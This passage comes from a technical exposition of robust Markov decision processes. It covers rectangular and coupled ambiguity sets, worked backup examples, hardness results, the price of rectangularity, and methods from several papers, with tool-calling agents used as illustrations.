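4. Repeat for all states until the largest change in any entry is at most $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$. The guess before that last update is then within $\epsilon$ of $v^*$ everywhere.
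5. In each state, use the choice that was best in the last backup.

Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the first round changes the values by at most 1. By Grand-Clément's bound, 70 rounds are enough to compute the values to within $\epsilon=0.01$. The resulting policy can be further from optimal than the values are, because a small error in the values may lead to a wrong choice at every step. Its worst-case loss is at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.18 here. The planner needs at most 98 rounds to reduce that to 0.01.

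Another method, policy iteration, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In a robust problem, each evaluation requires solving the adversary's whole MDP, so a round takes much more computation than a round of value iteration.

### One backup by hand

Suppose an action can lead to three next states, with current values of 10, 5 and 0. The nominal probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the expected next value is

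$$0.6\cdot 10+0.3\cdot 5+0.1\cdot 0=7.5 .$$

Let the ambiguity set contain every distribution $p$ whose L1 distance from the nominal distribution $\hat p$ is at most 0.4:

$$\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le 0.4 .$$

Moving an amount of probability $m$ from one state to another lowers one entry by $m$ and raises another by $m$, so it uses $2m$ of the radius. The adversary can therefore move 0.2. It does the most damage by taking it from the best state and giving it to the worst:

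| Next-state value | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The expected next value falls to $0.4\cdot 10+0.3\cdot 5=5.5$. With no immediate reward and $\gamma=0.9$, the backup gives this action a value of 4.95, compared with 6.75 under the nominal model.

If the best state's probability is at least half the radius, the loss is half the radius times the gap between the best and worst values. For larger radii, the adversary moves all of the best state's probability to the worst state, then takes from the next best. With a radius of 1.6, it moves 0.8 in total, leaving probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 and an expected next value of 0.5. Computing an L1 backup therefore takes little more than sorting the next states by value.

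Suppose a second action leads with certainty to a state worth 6. The nominal planner prefers the first action, which has an expected next value of 7.5, while the robust planner prefers the second, because 6 exceeds the first action's worst case of 5.5. The robust planner's preference changes at a radius of 0.3, where the first action's worst case is 6.

In later rounds, the values 10, 5 and 0 may change, and a different state may become the worst. The adversary may then choose a different row, even though the ambiguity set stays the same.

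### When the agent has to randomize

With an sa-rectangular set, some optimal policy takes the same action every time it visits a given state. The worst distribution for each action does not depend on how often the agent takes that action. Mixing two actions therefore gives a weighted average of their worst-case values, which cannot exceed the better of the two.

An s-rectangular set can make mixing worthwhile. Suppose the agent has two tools, each with the three outcomes and probabilities above, and the designer limits the sum of their L1 distances to 0.4. If the agent always uses the first tool, the adversary spends the whole budget on it, and the expected next value is 5.5. The second tool gives the same result. If the agent uses the first tool with probability $x$, the adversary does best to spend everything on the tool the agent uses more often, and the worst-case value is

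$$7.5-2\max\{x,1-x\}.$$

This reaches its maximum of 6.5 at $x=1/2$. Wherever the adversary uses its budget, half of the damage falls on a tool the agent ends up not using.

The set's shape also affects whether the agent uses the tools or takes the certain alternative worth 6. If the designer replaced the shared-budget set with the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it, both tools could deteriorate by the full 0.4 at the same time. Each would then be worth 5.5 in the worst case, so the agent would take the certain alternative. With the shared budget, it uses the tools and guarantees 6.5.

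A policy may need to mix many actions, but how many depends on the number of independent directions in the uncertainty. Grand-Clément proves that if the rows in a state can vary in $d$ dimensions, the agent never needs to mix more than $d+1$ actions there. If one unknown number determines everything uncertain about a state, two actions are enough.

The best mixture may also involve irrational probabilities. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, all the data are integers or simple fractions, but the agent must choose one action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 0.73. Value iteration only approximates such a policy, which is good enough in practice.

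For a compact, convex s-rectangular set, the best guarantee is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits first. This property, called strong duality, implies that the robust policy is also optimal in the ordinary sense for some worst-case kernel. In the two-tool example, that kernel divides the budget equally and makes each tool worth 6.5. A designer can inspect the kernel to see what environment the policy is designed for. But solving the ordinary MDP for that kernel may not produce the robust policy. In the example, always using the first tool is also optimal for that kernel, but it guarantees only 5.5.

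### Faster backups for s-rectangular sets

For an s-rectangular set, each backup involves a contest between the agent's mixture and the adversary's rows. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem solved these contests with general-purpose commercial solvers, which suits mainly small problems. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, develop much faster methods for sets of the form

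$$\sum_a d_a(p_{sa},\hat p_{sa})\le\kappa ,$$

where $d_a$ measures how far the probabilities for action $a$ lie from their nominal values and $\kappa$ is the total budget. The two-tool example has this form, with L1 distance as $d_a$ and $\kappa=0.4$.

Their approach breaks each backup into simpler projection problems. For a proposed value $\beta$, the planner computes how far each action's row must move from the nominal one to bring that action's value down to $\beta$. If the total distance fits within the budget, the adversary can keep the agent's value at or below $\beta$. Otherwise $\beta$ is too low. In the two-tool example, lowering one tool's value from 7.5 to $\beta$ uses $(7.5-\beta)/5$ of the budget, so lowering both uses the full 0.4 when $\beta=6.5$. This matches the value found above, without a search over mixtures.

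Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers for sets based on the 1-norm (the L1 distance), the 2-norm and $\phi$-divergences such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. This weakens the case for choosing an sa-rectangular set just to save computing time, at least when the problem is small enough to list its states.

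The form of the budget excludes some s-rectangular sets, including those defined by distances that cannot be split into one term per action and those in which a few hidden factors determine the probabilities. Ho and colleagues also discuss an earlier shortcut by Derman and colleagues, which replaces the adversary with penalty terms and takes almost no longer than ordinary planning. But the shortcut's worst-case "probabilities" can be negative or fail to add up to 1, so the policy may guard against environments that cannot exist.

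### What goes wrong without rectangularity

With a coupled set, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting an argument by Goh and coauthors that turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem into an evaluation problem. That problem is to decide whether a route through a directed graph can visit every vertex exactly once and return to its start.

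Each of the graph's $n$ vertices is a state, and the agent has only one action. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities along the graph's edges. Each row of the transition matrix must sum to 1, as usual, and so must each column. The column condition couples the states, because the more probability one state sends to a vertex, the less the others can send there. The agent starts at vertex $s_0$ and earns 1 whenever it is there, so the adversary wants to keep it away for as long as possible.

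The column condition limits how long that can be. It implies that the average time to return to $s_0$ is at most $n$ steps. Variation in the return time only helps the agent, because early returns gain more discounted reward than late ones lose. The agent's return is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

and the adversary achieves this minimum only if every trip takes exactly $n$ steps. A Hamiltonian cycle gives the adversary a way to do that. Conversely, suppose every trip takes exactly $n$ steps. Any matrix whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a mixture of permutation matrices, in which each state leads to one other with certainty. If one of the permutations in the mixture led back to $s_0$ early, some trips would be too short. Each must therefore follow a cycle through all $n$ vertices. A program that could always tell whether the worst-case return equals this minimum would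 solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

Dropping the column condition makes the computation easy but can change the answer a lot. With four vertices, edges between every pair and $\gamma=0.9$, the true worst-case return is about 2.91. Without the condition, the adversary can send the agent back and forth between two other vertices forever, so the agent earns only the initial reward of 1.

Coupling can also make memory useful, even when the set has no gap. In the earlier request-format example, memory helped because there was a gap between the set's two kernels. Suppose instead that some servers run an old version of a service and others a new one, and each contact reaches an old server with unknown probability $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent must choose a request format, and the client software repeats a failed request once in the same format. Before choosing, the agent sees a status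 message that reveals the version of the server that sent it, but the state does not record the message.

A stationary policy cannot use the message. If it picks the old format with probability $x$, its success probability can be as low as $\min\{x,1-x\}$, so it guarantees at most 1/2. A policy with memory can use the format that matches the message. The old format then succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^2$ and the new one with probability $1-p^2$, and the overall success probability is

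$$p\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)+(1-p)(1-p^2)=1-p(1-p)\ge\frac{3}{4}.$$

No policy can guarantee more, because either format succeeds with probability 3/4 when $p=1/2$. The message helps because the same $p$ governs the message, the request and the retry. An s-rectangular set would give each its own value of $p$, so the message would give no information about the request.

Finally, a coupled set may have no policy that is optimal from every starting distribution. In a version of Grand-Clément's example adapted to agents, an agent handles two kinds of jobs, and one unknown $p$ between 0 and 1 affects both. The best action on a job of the first kind earns $1-p$ on average. The agent can decline a job of the second kind and earn 0, or accept it and earn $2p-1$ on average.

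If every job is of the second kind, the agent should decline, because accepting earns $-1$ when $p=0$. But if both kinds are equally likely, it should accept half the jobs of the second kind. Its expected return is then

$$\frac{1}{2}(1-p)+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}(2p-1)=\frac{1}{4},$$

whatever $p$ is. Always declining guarantees nothing, since $p$ could be 1. Accepting some jobs of the second kind works as insurance, because they pay well exactly when jobs of the first kind pay badly.

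The right policy for this agent depends on the mix of jobs it expects, so developers would have to recompute it if the mix changed. The agent would also have a reason to abandon its plan partway through, because once a job of the second kind arrives, accepting half the time could earn as little as $-1/2$, while declining guarantees 0. Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity condition rules out this dynamic inconsistency.

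### Why dynamic programming needs rectangular sets

These problems might seem to leave room for some other broad class of sets that dynamic programming can handle. Grand-Clément proves that there is none, if the method has to work for every reward function. For any compact set $\mathcal{P}$, three statements are equivalent:

1. For all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors, the solution of the robust Bellman equation gives the best guarantee over the convex hull of $\mathcal{P}$, which consists of $\mathcal{P}$ and all mixtures of its members.
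2. For any table of numbers $U(s,a,s')$, some single kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ minimizes $\sum_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')U(s,a,s')$ in every state at once.
3. The convex hull of $\mathcal{P}$ is s-rectangular.

The second statement is the simultaneous solvability property. The two-state example from the discussion of changing kernels shows how it can fail. In that example, the agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same, and both states lead to $s_0$ with the same probability $\lambda$. The worst $\lambda$ is 0 in $s_0$ and 1 in $s_1$, so no single kernel is worst in both. Suppose only the first step counts and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. Its true expected return is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda+\frac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)=\frac{1}{2}$ for every kernel in the set, but the Bellman equation gives 0.

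The proof that the first statement implies the second also sets $\gamma=0$, so that only immediate rewards matter, and adjusts the rewards so that choosing all actions with equal probability is optimal in every state. The Bellman equation adds up the worst cases for the separate states, whereas the true return must come from one kernel. If the two values are equal when every starting state is equally likely, a single kernel must give the worst case in every state.

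To show that the second statement implies the third, suppose the convex hull is not s-rectangular. Then one can combine rows from different kernels into a new kernel outside the hull. Because the hull is convex, some linear function of the probabilities is lower at the new kernel than anywhere in the hull. Let $U$ be the coefficients of that function. By simultaneous solvability, a single kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ reaches the lowest possible value in each state, so no combination of rows can do better, which is a contradiction. The third statement implies the first by the strong duality result for convex s-rectangular sets.

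A parallel theorem covers the simpler Bellman equation that considers one action at a time. This equation works for all rewards exactly when the convex hull is sa-rectangular.

Two further theorems start from policies rather than from the Bellman equation, for problems with at least two states and two actions. For a compact, convex set, a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution exists for all rewards and discount factors exactly when the set is s-rectangular. The proof uses a coupled set in which the worst row for some state depends on whether the agent is sure to start there. It then constructs rewards for which the supposed optimal policy must use every action in that state. A policy that mixes actions can be optimal against a row only if those actions are equally good against it. Here they would have to be equally good against two different rows, which the construction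 makes impossible.

If that policy must also be deterministic, the convex hull has to be sa-rectangular. Otherwise there is a state where the adversary can make any one action go badly but not all of them at once, as with the two tools on a shared budget. For some rewards, every deterministic policy then guarantees 0, while an even mixture guarantees more.

The theorems concern the convex hull because some members of a set may never change the worst-case value. In Grand-Clément's example, four kernels form the corners of a square, and together they are a rectangular set. Adding the center of the square breaks rectangularity, since combining rows from the center and a corner gives a kernel outside the set. But the center is never the only worst case, so dynamic programming still works.

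Designers have more room than this because the condition is "for all rewards", and an agent usually has one reward function. A coupled set may be solvable for that function even if it would not be for others. Grand-Clément points out that several coupled sets keep some of the advantages of rectangular ones when rewards depend only on the current state and action.

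## Measuring the price of rectangularity

Planning with coupled sets is hard, so designers often settle for the rectangular extension. The price of rectangularity is the return they lose by doing so, which can be zero or more than half of what the agent could have achieved.

### Two calls and one routing share

Suppose a provider is moving a service to a new version. It routes a fixed share $p$ of requests, chosen at random, to the new version and the rest to the old one. An agent's developers know only that $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent's task needs two calls. The first works only on the old version and the second only on the new, so they succeed with probabilities $1-p$ and $p$. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it finishes the task and 0 if it fails. Before starting, it can instead hand the task to a human for a reward of 0.10. The example ignores discounting, which hardly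 matters over two steps.

| Routing share | First call works | Second call works | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both calls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 for both calls | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 for both calls | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 for the first, 0.2 for the second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

With one shared $p$, the success rate is $p(1-p)$, which is always at least 0.16. This is above 0.10, so the agent should proceed. But the two calls start from different states, and a rectangular set gives each state its own $p$. The adversary can then use 0.8 for the first call and 0.2 for the second, which lowers the success rate to 0.04, so the agent hands the task over.

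Rectangularity lowers the agent's guarantee by 0.06 per task, from 0.16 to 0.10. The loss in a likely environment can be larger. If the true share is 0.5, proceeding would earn 0.25, so handing over loses 0.15, or 60% of the available return.

A pessimistic estimate does harm only if it changes what the agent does. If handing over to the human were worth 0.03, the agent would proceed under either set, and if it were worth 0.20, the agent would hand over under either. The two sets lead to different decisions only when handing over is worth between 0.04 and 0.16. The ratio between the two worst-case success rates grows with longer tasks. For a task that needs two such pairs of calls, the worst success rate is 0.0256 with one shared $p$ and 0.0016 with independent values, a ratio of 16 instead of 4.

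Better data can also remove the price of rectangularity. If $p$ lies within $d$ of 0.5, the coupled worst case is $0.25-d^2$ and the rectangular one is $(0.5-d)^2$. The coupled adversary does only $d^2$ of damage, which is very little when $d$ is small, because whatever hurts one call helps the other. The rectangular adversary's damage, $d-d^2$, shrinks more slowly as $d$ falls, but once the developers have narrowed $p$ to between 0.32 and 0.68, the rectangular planner proceeds too.

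### When the price is zero

If an outage parameter replaces the routing share, both calls use the same server, and each works with the same unknown probability $q$, between 0.5 and 0.9. The task succeeds with probability $q^2$, which is 0.25 in the worst case. A rectangular adversary may choose a separate $q$ for each call, but it picks 0.5 both times, so the worst case is still 0.25. The rectangular extension contains many kernels that the shared server could never produce, but none is worse for the agent than the worst one it could produce.

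For a fixed policy, the two sets give the same worst case exactly when some kernel in the coupled set attains the rectangular minimum. This requires one value of the shared cause to be worst for every transition that affects the result. That is true of an outage that hurts both calls, but not of a routing share that helps one call and hurts the other. Both examples assume that the shared cause stays fixed during the task. If the adversary can change it between calls, 0.04 is the correct worst case for the routing example, and the gap between the two sets' worst cases again disappears.

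### Sets built from shared factors

Several kinds of coupled set have efficient algorithms, and some of them turn out to have no price to avoid. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, studied sets in which a small number $r$ of unknown distributions, called factors, determine every row of the kernel:

$$P(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i,\qquad w^i\in\mathcal{W}^i .$$

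The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known and add up to 1. Each factor $w^i$ is a distribution over next states, which the adversary chooses from a set $\mathcal{W}^i$ independently of the other factors. An ambiguity set with this structure is called r-rectangular. For example, a service might have several pools of servers. A request goes to pool $i$ with known probability $u_{sa}(i)$, and the pool draws the next state from an unknown distribution that is the same for every request it handles.

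The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the worst distribution for each factor under the current values, then lets each state choose its best action given those $r$ results. With ten factors and 1,000 state-action pairs, a round needs ten minimizations instead of 1,000. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and accuracy $\epsilon$, Goyal and Grand-Clement bound the running time by a multiple of

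$$r\,S^3\log^2(1/\epsilon)+S\,A\log(1/\epsilon).$$

The result is a stationary policy with the best worst-case return over the set, and it never needs to randomize.

Grand-Clément shows in the 2026 lecture notes that the price of rectangularity is zero for compact r-rectangular sets when rewards do not depend on the next state. Every stationary policy then has the same worst case over the r-rectangular set as over its sa-rectangular extension. The two sets also give the same best guarantee and have the same deterministic policies that are optimal from every starting state.

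This is because, in a single backup, once the reward is fixed, the adversary's choice matters only through the values of the next states. Those values are the same for every row that uses a given pool, so the same response distribution from that pool is worst for all of them, and letting the adversary choose separately for each row changes nothing. Equivalently, each pool can be treated as an extra state that the agent passes through. The transition into the pool is then known, the transition out of it is uncertain, and the enlarged problem is an ordinary sa-rectangular one.

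The result still holds if the weights also vary, as long as they do so independently for each state-action pair. A related result covers sets that are s-rectangular in some states and r-rectangular in the others, and compares them with their s-rectangular extensions. Grand-Clément suggests that working with the rectangular sets directly may be easier. A factor model can still save computation and may describe the evidence more naturally, but it does not by itself make the agent less cautious.

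### What the healthcare experiment compared

This changes how to interpret an experiment by Goyal and Grand-Clement that seemed to favour coupled sets. They modelled a patient with five living health states and an absorbing state for death. At each step a doctor prescribes a low, medium or high drug dose, which earns a reward of 10, 8 or 6 respectively while the patient is alive. The discount factor is 0.95. Returns are scaled so that the best policy for the nominal model earns 100 under that model. $\tau$ limits how far any single probability may move from its nominal value or, in the factor set, how far any entry of the factors may move.

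| | $\tau=0.05$ | $\tau=0.07$ | $\tau=0.09$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, worst case over the factor set | 50.26 | 41.74 | 35.63 |
| Nominal policy, worst case over the s-rectangular set | 45.75 | 37.37 | 31.51 |
| Factor-set policy, nominal return | 100.00 | 92.92 | 92.92 |
| Factor-set policy, worst case over the factor set | 50.26 | 42.29 | 36.56 |
| s-rectangular policy, nominal return | 91.48 | 91.35 | 89.56 |
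| s-rectangular policy, worst case over the s-rectangular set | 52.09 | 44.39 | 38.69 |

The factor-set policy earned more than the s-rectangular policy under the nominal model at every $\tau$. It also did better on 10,000 kernels drawn at random around the nominal one. When the random changes had the same low-rank structure as the factors, it averaged 98.66 at $\tau=0.05$, against 90.16 for the s-rectangular policy. When every entry could change independently, the averages at $\tau=0.09$ were 73.77 and 64.94. Goyal and Grand-Clement concluded that the factor model was less conservative.

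But they built the s-rectangular set separately around the nominal kernel, with its own budget, instead of extending the factor set. In the factor set, the entries of each factor can move by at most $\sqrt{6}\,\tau$ in total, about $2.4\tau$, and this limit carries over to every row. In the s-rectangular set, the three rows of a state share a total of $\sqrt{18}\,\tau$, about $4.2\tau$, and the adversary can use all of it on one row. If a doctor always prescribes the same dose in a given state, only one of these rows matters. The s-rectangular adversary can move that row about 1.7 times as far, and this difference has nothing to do with coupling between states.

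The table confirms that the s-rectangular set does not contain the first set. Enlarging a set cannot raise the best guarantee, but the best guarantee is higher over the s-rectangular set at all three values of $\tau$ (52.09 against 50.26 at the smallest $\tau$).

Rewards in this experiment depend only on the patient's state and the dose, so the 2026 result applies. If the comparison had used the factor set's own sa-rectangular extension, the worst cases in the table would have been the same as the factor set's. The experiment therefore measured the effect of two different budgets, and the price of rectangularity for its factor set was zero. At $\tau=0.05$ the factor-set policy matched the nominal policy in both nominal and worst-case return, so its good averages there did not come from added robustness.

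### Where factor sets stop helping

The price of rectangularity is zero here on the condition that rewards don't depend on the next state. If they do, different next states can be bad for two rows that share a factor. Grand-Clément proves, with an argument found using ChatGPT, that even evaluating a fixed policy can then be NP-hard with a single factor.

As with other coupled sets, memory can then be valuable. Another example from the notes has two states, and the next state is the first one with the same unknown probability $p$ whatever the agent does. The agent is rewarded for betting correctly on the next state. The best stationary policy guarantees $-\frac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}$, which is $-3.33$ at $\gamma=0.9$. If the agent instead observes one transition and then bets that $p$ favours the state it reached, it guarantees $-2.66$.

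Factor sets also cannot express the routing example. A factor is a distribution over next states, so rows that share a factor must lead to the same next states. A successful first call leads to the second call, while a successful second call finishes the task. The two rows have the same success probability, but the only next state they share is failure. The same problem arises with any tool whose unknown reliability is equal at several stages of a task, which is probably the most common kind of coupling for an agent that calls tools.

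### Parameters shared across the kernel

A parametric MDP can express this coupling directly, because each transition probability is a formula, such as $p$ or $1-p$, in a few unknown parameters. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, communication succeeds with probability $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the channels' unknown reliabilities and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known weights determined by the position.

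The method uses observed transitions to compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, then keeps only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals. This region contains the true parameters with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a chosen $\delta$. When it does, a policy performs at least as well in the true environment as in its worst case over the region. Occasionally no parameter values satisfy every interval, so the method includes a fallback for an empty region.

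Because the region defines a coupled set, Schnitzer and colleagues plan with rectangular sets of varying tightness that contain it, which keeps the guarantee. These sets can be less conservative when each call's interval is computed from the region instead of taken directly from the logs. Suppose the agent's logs put the first call's success rate between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.2 and 0.5. Treated separately, these intervals give a worst case of $0.3\cdot 0.2=0.06$, and the agent hands over. But the first call succeeds with probability $1-p$ and the second with probability $p$, so the first interval puts $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the second puts it between 0.2 and 0.5, and together they put it between 0.3 and 0.5. Recomputing each call's interval from this region gives 0.5 to 0.7 for the first and 0.3 to 0.5 for the second.

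The rectangular worst case is now $0.5\cdot 0.3=0.15$, and the agent proceeds. The exact coupled value is 0.21. So using the shared parameter to interpret the data, but not to plan, recovers most of the loss in this case and leads to the right decision. Schnitzer and colleagues report substantially tighter uncertainty estimates on benchmark problems than separate intervals give.

With only one or two parameters, developers may not need special algorithms to examine a fixed policy. For a single parameter $p$, they can run an ordinary evaluation at each of 100 values, although the worst value could lie between two of them. With five parameters, a grid with 100 values per parameter has ten billion points.

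### Factored models and long deployments

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) uses factored MDPs, in which hidden factors affect many transitions at once. For instance, a patient's genetic background influences how several conditions progress. Because the factors may depend on one another and the transition probabilities may depend on them nonlinearly, the resulting ambiguity set is generally not r-rectangular, and no standard Bellman equation applies.

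Wang and Si obtain a guarantee without one, for agents that run indefinitely under a fixed kernel and care about their average reward per step. They use the idea of regret, the total by which an agent falls short of the best average reward for the true kernel. If a learning policy's expected regret grows more slowly than time, uniformly over all kernels in the set, then its average shortfall goes to zero and the policy is robust-optimal. Its guarantee equals

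$$\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \text{(average reward of }\pi\text{ under }P),$$

which is what a planner who knew the kernel would earn in the least favourable case. Suitable learning algorithms exist under a condition called weak communication, which roughly means that the agent can always find its way back to any state that matters in the long run. Without such a condition, there are sets for which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time.

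The long-run average does not show how much reward is lost during learning. After $T$ steps, standard learning algorithms may have lost reward of order $\sqrt{T}$, which grows without limit. Wang and Si construct a policy that avoids this. It follows the best policy for the worst-case kernel while testing statistically whether the observed transitions fit that kernel. If they do not, it switches to learning for the rest of the current period. Its expected shortfall against the guaranteed average stays below a constant, however long it runs. Designers still have to find the worst-case kernel, which is hard for a large coupled set.

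### One budget for the whole kernel

Coupling can also come from a limit on total error, with no shared cause. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets of the form

$$\mathcal{U}_p=\Big\{P:\ \|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta,\ \ \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')=1\ \text{for all } s,a\Big\}.$$

Here $p$ specifies the norm, so $p=2$ gives ordinary straight-line distance. All rows share a single budget $\beta$, so an adversary that uses more of it in one state has less for the others.

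Kumar and colleagues split the adversary's problem into two decisions. The adversary first divides the budget among the state-action pairs, which produces an sa-rectangular set, and then picks the worst kernel in that set. The coupled set is the union of the rectangular sets for all possible divisions. For a fixed policy, the worst kernel is $\hat P-bk^{\top}$, where $b$ is the amount of budget each pair receives and $k$ is a direction of change shared by all pairs. A binary search then finds the worst-case return, halving the error bound at each step.

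Each step of the search requires solving a difficult maximization problem. For $p=2$, the proposed method finds an approximate answer in time of order $S^3A^3$. If the approximation misses the maximum, it underestimates the damage the adversary can do, so the computed return may be slightly too high to serve as a guarantee. In the experiments, a general-purpose optimizer found slightly greater damage on average, though it sometimes got stuck at a poor answer. Wang and Si report that related work by Kumar and coauthors evaluates policies exactly in polynomial time for $p=1$. Finding a good policy takes longer than evaluating one, and the bound on the number of iterations grows like $\epsilon^{-8}$.

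The method also assumes that $\beta$ is small enough for every kernel in the set to have valid probabilities. If the nominal model gives any transition zero probability, this assumption fails for every positive $\beta$, because the adversary could make that probability negative. Models of software tools usually contain many such transitions.

Kumar and colleagues argue for joint budgets by comparing volumes. As the number of states grows, the coupled set occupies an exponentially shrinking fraction of its rectangular extension, most of which lies in corners where every row is badly wrong at once. Those corners are implausible, but volume is a poor measure of lost return because a policy's guarantee depends only on the worst kernel in the set. For a small budget and $p=2$, the damage is roughly proportional to $\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,b(s,a)$, where $d(s,a)$ is how often the policy uses each pair.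 If a policy uses $n$ pairs equally often, the rectangular adversary does about $\sqrt{n}$ times as much damage as the coupled one. For 100 pairs, that is a factor of ten, which is large but far from exponential. If the policy uses one pair nearly all the time, the factor is close to 1.

### Budgets for bad luck over time

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposes a different kind of budget, which lets the adversary depart from the nominal kernel at most $k$ times during a run.

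Suppose a task needs three successful calls, each of which works with probability 0.9 normally and 0.5 during an outage. If every call may fall in an outage, the worst-case success rate is $0.5^3=0.125$. If at most one call may, it is $0.5\cdot 0.9^2=0.405$. An agent for which handing the task over is worth 0.30 would proceed only in the second case.

To solve such a problem, the planner adds the number of remaining departures, $j$, to the state:

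$$v_j(s)=\max_a\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\big(r+\gamma v_j(s')\big),\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r+\gamma v_{j-1}(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $r$ means $r(s,a,s')$. The first term is the value if the adversary makes no departure at this step, and the second is the value if it makes one. When $j=0$, only the first term applies. The planner therefore works with $k+1$ copies of the state space, and the resulting policy is optimal among policies that may depend on the count.

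The model's weakness is that the agent must know the count. As Grand-Clément points out, the agent in an ordinary robust MDP sees only the next state, which seldom reveals the distribution that produced it. An agent cannot tell from one failed call whether the tool was in an outage or just failed as it normally does one time in ten. The model would be usable if a status page reliably announced outages.

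The idea extends to k-rectangular sets, which Mannor, Mebel and Xu introduced later. They apply to runs of fixed length that visit no state twice. After each step the agent learns the full row that the adversary chose, which may narrow the rows possible in other states. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states whose rows are still unknown, the set of remaining possibilities is always one of at most $k$ sets, whatever the agent has learned elsewhere. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because learning one row doesn't narrow the possibilities for another. A budget of $K$ departures gives $k=K+1$. The planner tracks which of the $k$ cases applies, so it needs at most $k$ times as many states.

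In the routing example, suppose the developers know that $p$ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Before the first call, all three values are possible for the second call. After the first call, only one is possible. This gives four cases, and the method recovers the value 0.16. If $p$ can be anything between 0.2 and 0.8, there are infinitely many cases and no finite $k$ is enough. Even with three values, the agent would have to see the routing share after the first call, but it sees only whether the call worked. Grand-Clément adds that some simple sets need a very large $k$, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to problems without a fixed length.

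### Slow drift in simulated robots

Learned policies give some evidence about what is lost by assuming rectangularity in problems too large for exact methods. In 2024, *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* tested the speed limit on the adversary described earlier, using five simulated robots, each with three uncertain physical parameters. A parameter such as a mass affects every state at once, so the kernels are coupled, but an adversary that can set the parameters to any values in their ranges at every step removes most of the effect of this coupling. The time-constrained version limited each step's move to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the adversary needed at least 1,000 steps to cross the whole range of one parameter.

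The table gives averages over the five robots and ten training runs. A score of 0 matches TD3, a non-robust learning method, and 1 matches M2TD3, a robust method whose adversary can jump. The time-constrained method adds the speed limit to M2TD3.

| Test | Time-constrained | M2TD3 | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst slow drift | 2.90 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| Worst fixed parameters | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
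| Average over fixed parameters | 2.91 | 1.00 | 1.68 |

Training for sudden jumps lowered performance considerably when the environment drifted slowly. Under the worst fixed parameters, the two robust methods scored about the same on average, but the time-constrained policy failed on the four-legged Ant robot. It scored $-0.06$ there, slightly worse than non-robust training, while M2TD3 scored 1.

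These numbers are only a rough measure of the price of rectangularity. Each robot's score is measured in units of the gap between TD3 and M2TD3 on that robot, so one robot with a small gap can dominate the average. The Hopper alone scored 5.16 under slow drift. Domain randomization, which does not optimize a worst case, also beat M2TD3 in that test. Some of M2TD3's deficit may therefore come from the difficulty of training against a jumping adversary, and an exact rectangular solution could do better.

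More recent work on coupled sets has focused on computation and guarantees. Besides the joint-budget methods, Wang and Si list gradient-based algorithms for general coupled sets, including some that reach globally optimal policy evaluation but require considerable computation. As of 2026, the robot scores are best treated as an early result because they come from one set of benchmarks and one family of learning algorithms.

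### Asking what could cause the worst kernel

A designer can often find out whether coupling matters without solving a coupled problem. Rectangular algorithms already compute the worst row for each state, and the designer can then work out what would cause each of those rows.

1. **Choose the policies to examine.** These should include the policy the designer would use under the nominal model, as well as the robust one. In the routing example, the robust policy hands the task over and never makes a call, so its worst kernel reveals nothing. The implausible kernel appears only when the designer evaluates the policy that the robust planner rejected.
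2. **Compute each policy's worst rectangular kernel.** Rows for states that the policy never reaches can be ignored. If several rows are equally bad, any of them will do.
3. **Work out what each row would require.** For the two calls, the rows require a routing share of 0.8 and then one of 0.2. For the outage example, both rows require a reliability of 0.5.
4. **Look for one cause that produces all the rows.** If a single kernel in the coupled set matches them, the coupled and rectangular worst cases are equal for that policy, and the designer can keep the rectangular result.
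5. **If there is none, bound the price.** Take any kernel that a real cause could produce and solve the ordinary MDP for it. No policy can guarantee more over the coupled set than the best policy earns under that one kernel. Subtracting the rectangular planner's guarantee gives an upper limit on the price.

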